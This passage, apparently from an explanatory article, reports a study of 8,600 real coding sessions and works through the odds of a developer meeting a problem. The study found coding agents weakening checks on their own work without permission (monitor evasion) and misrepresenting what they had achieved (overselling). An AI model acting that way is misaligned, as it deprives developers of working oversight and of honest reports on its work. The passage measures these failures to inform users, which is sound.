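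To estimate how often things go wrong, researchers need sessions that weren't selected for having gone wrong. The study that described the 16 blank answers comes closer to this, covering 8,600 real coding sessions from SWE-chat and the researchers' own work. It found severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of the SWE-chat sessions, meaning that the agent seriously weakened checks on its work without permission. It found severe overselling, in which the agent misrepresented what it had achieved, in 1.8%. A case counted as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as putting unreviewed code on a live system.

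If 1.9% applied independently to every session, a developer would have about a 62% chance of at least one severe case of monitor evasion in 50 sessions:

1 − 0.981⁵⁰ ≈ 62%

Real risks vary with the user, the task and the agent. Language models judged the cases, with a second model checking the severe ones. The study's two categories don't cover everything that can go wrong. For example, they wouldn't include an agent deleting the wrong file by mistake.

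The shop owner can keep a similar count by recording every session and every action they had to stop or undo. Even after 100 sessions without a problem, problems could still occur in about 3% of sessions, because at that rate there is roughly a 5% chance of seeing none in 100. This assumes the owner would have noticed every problem.
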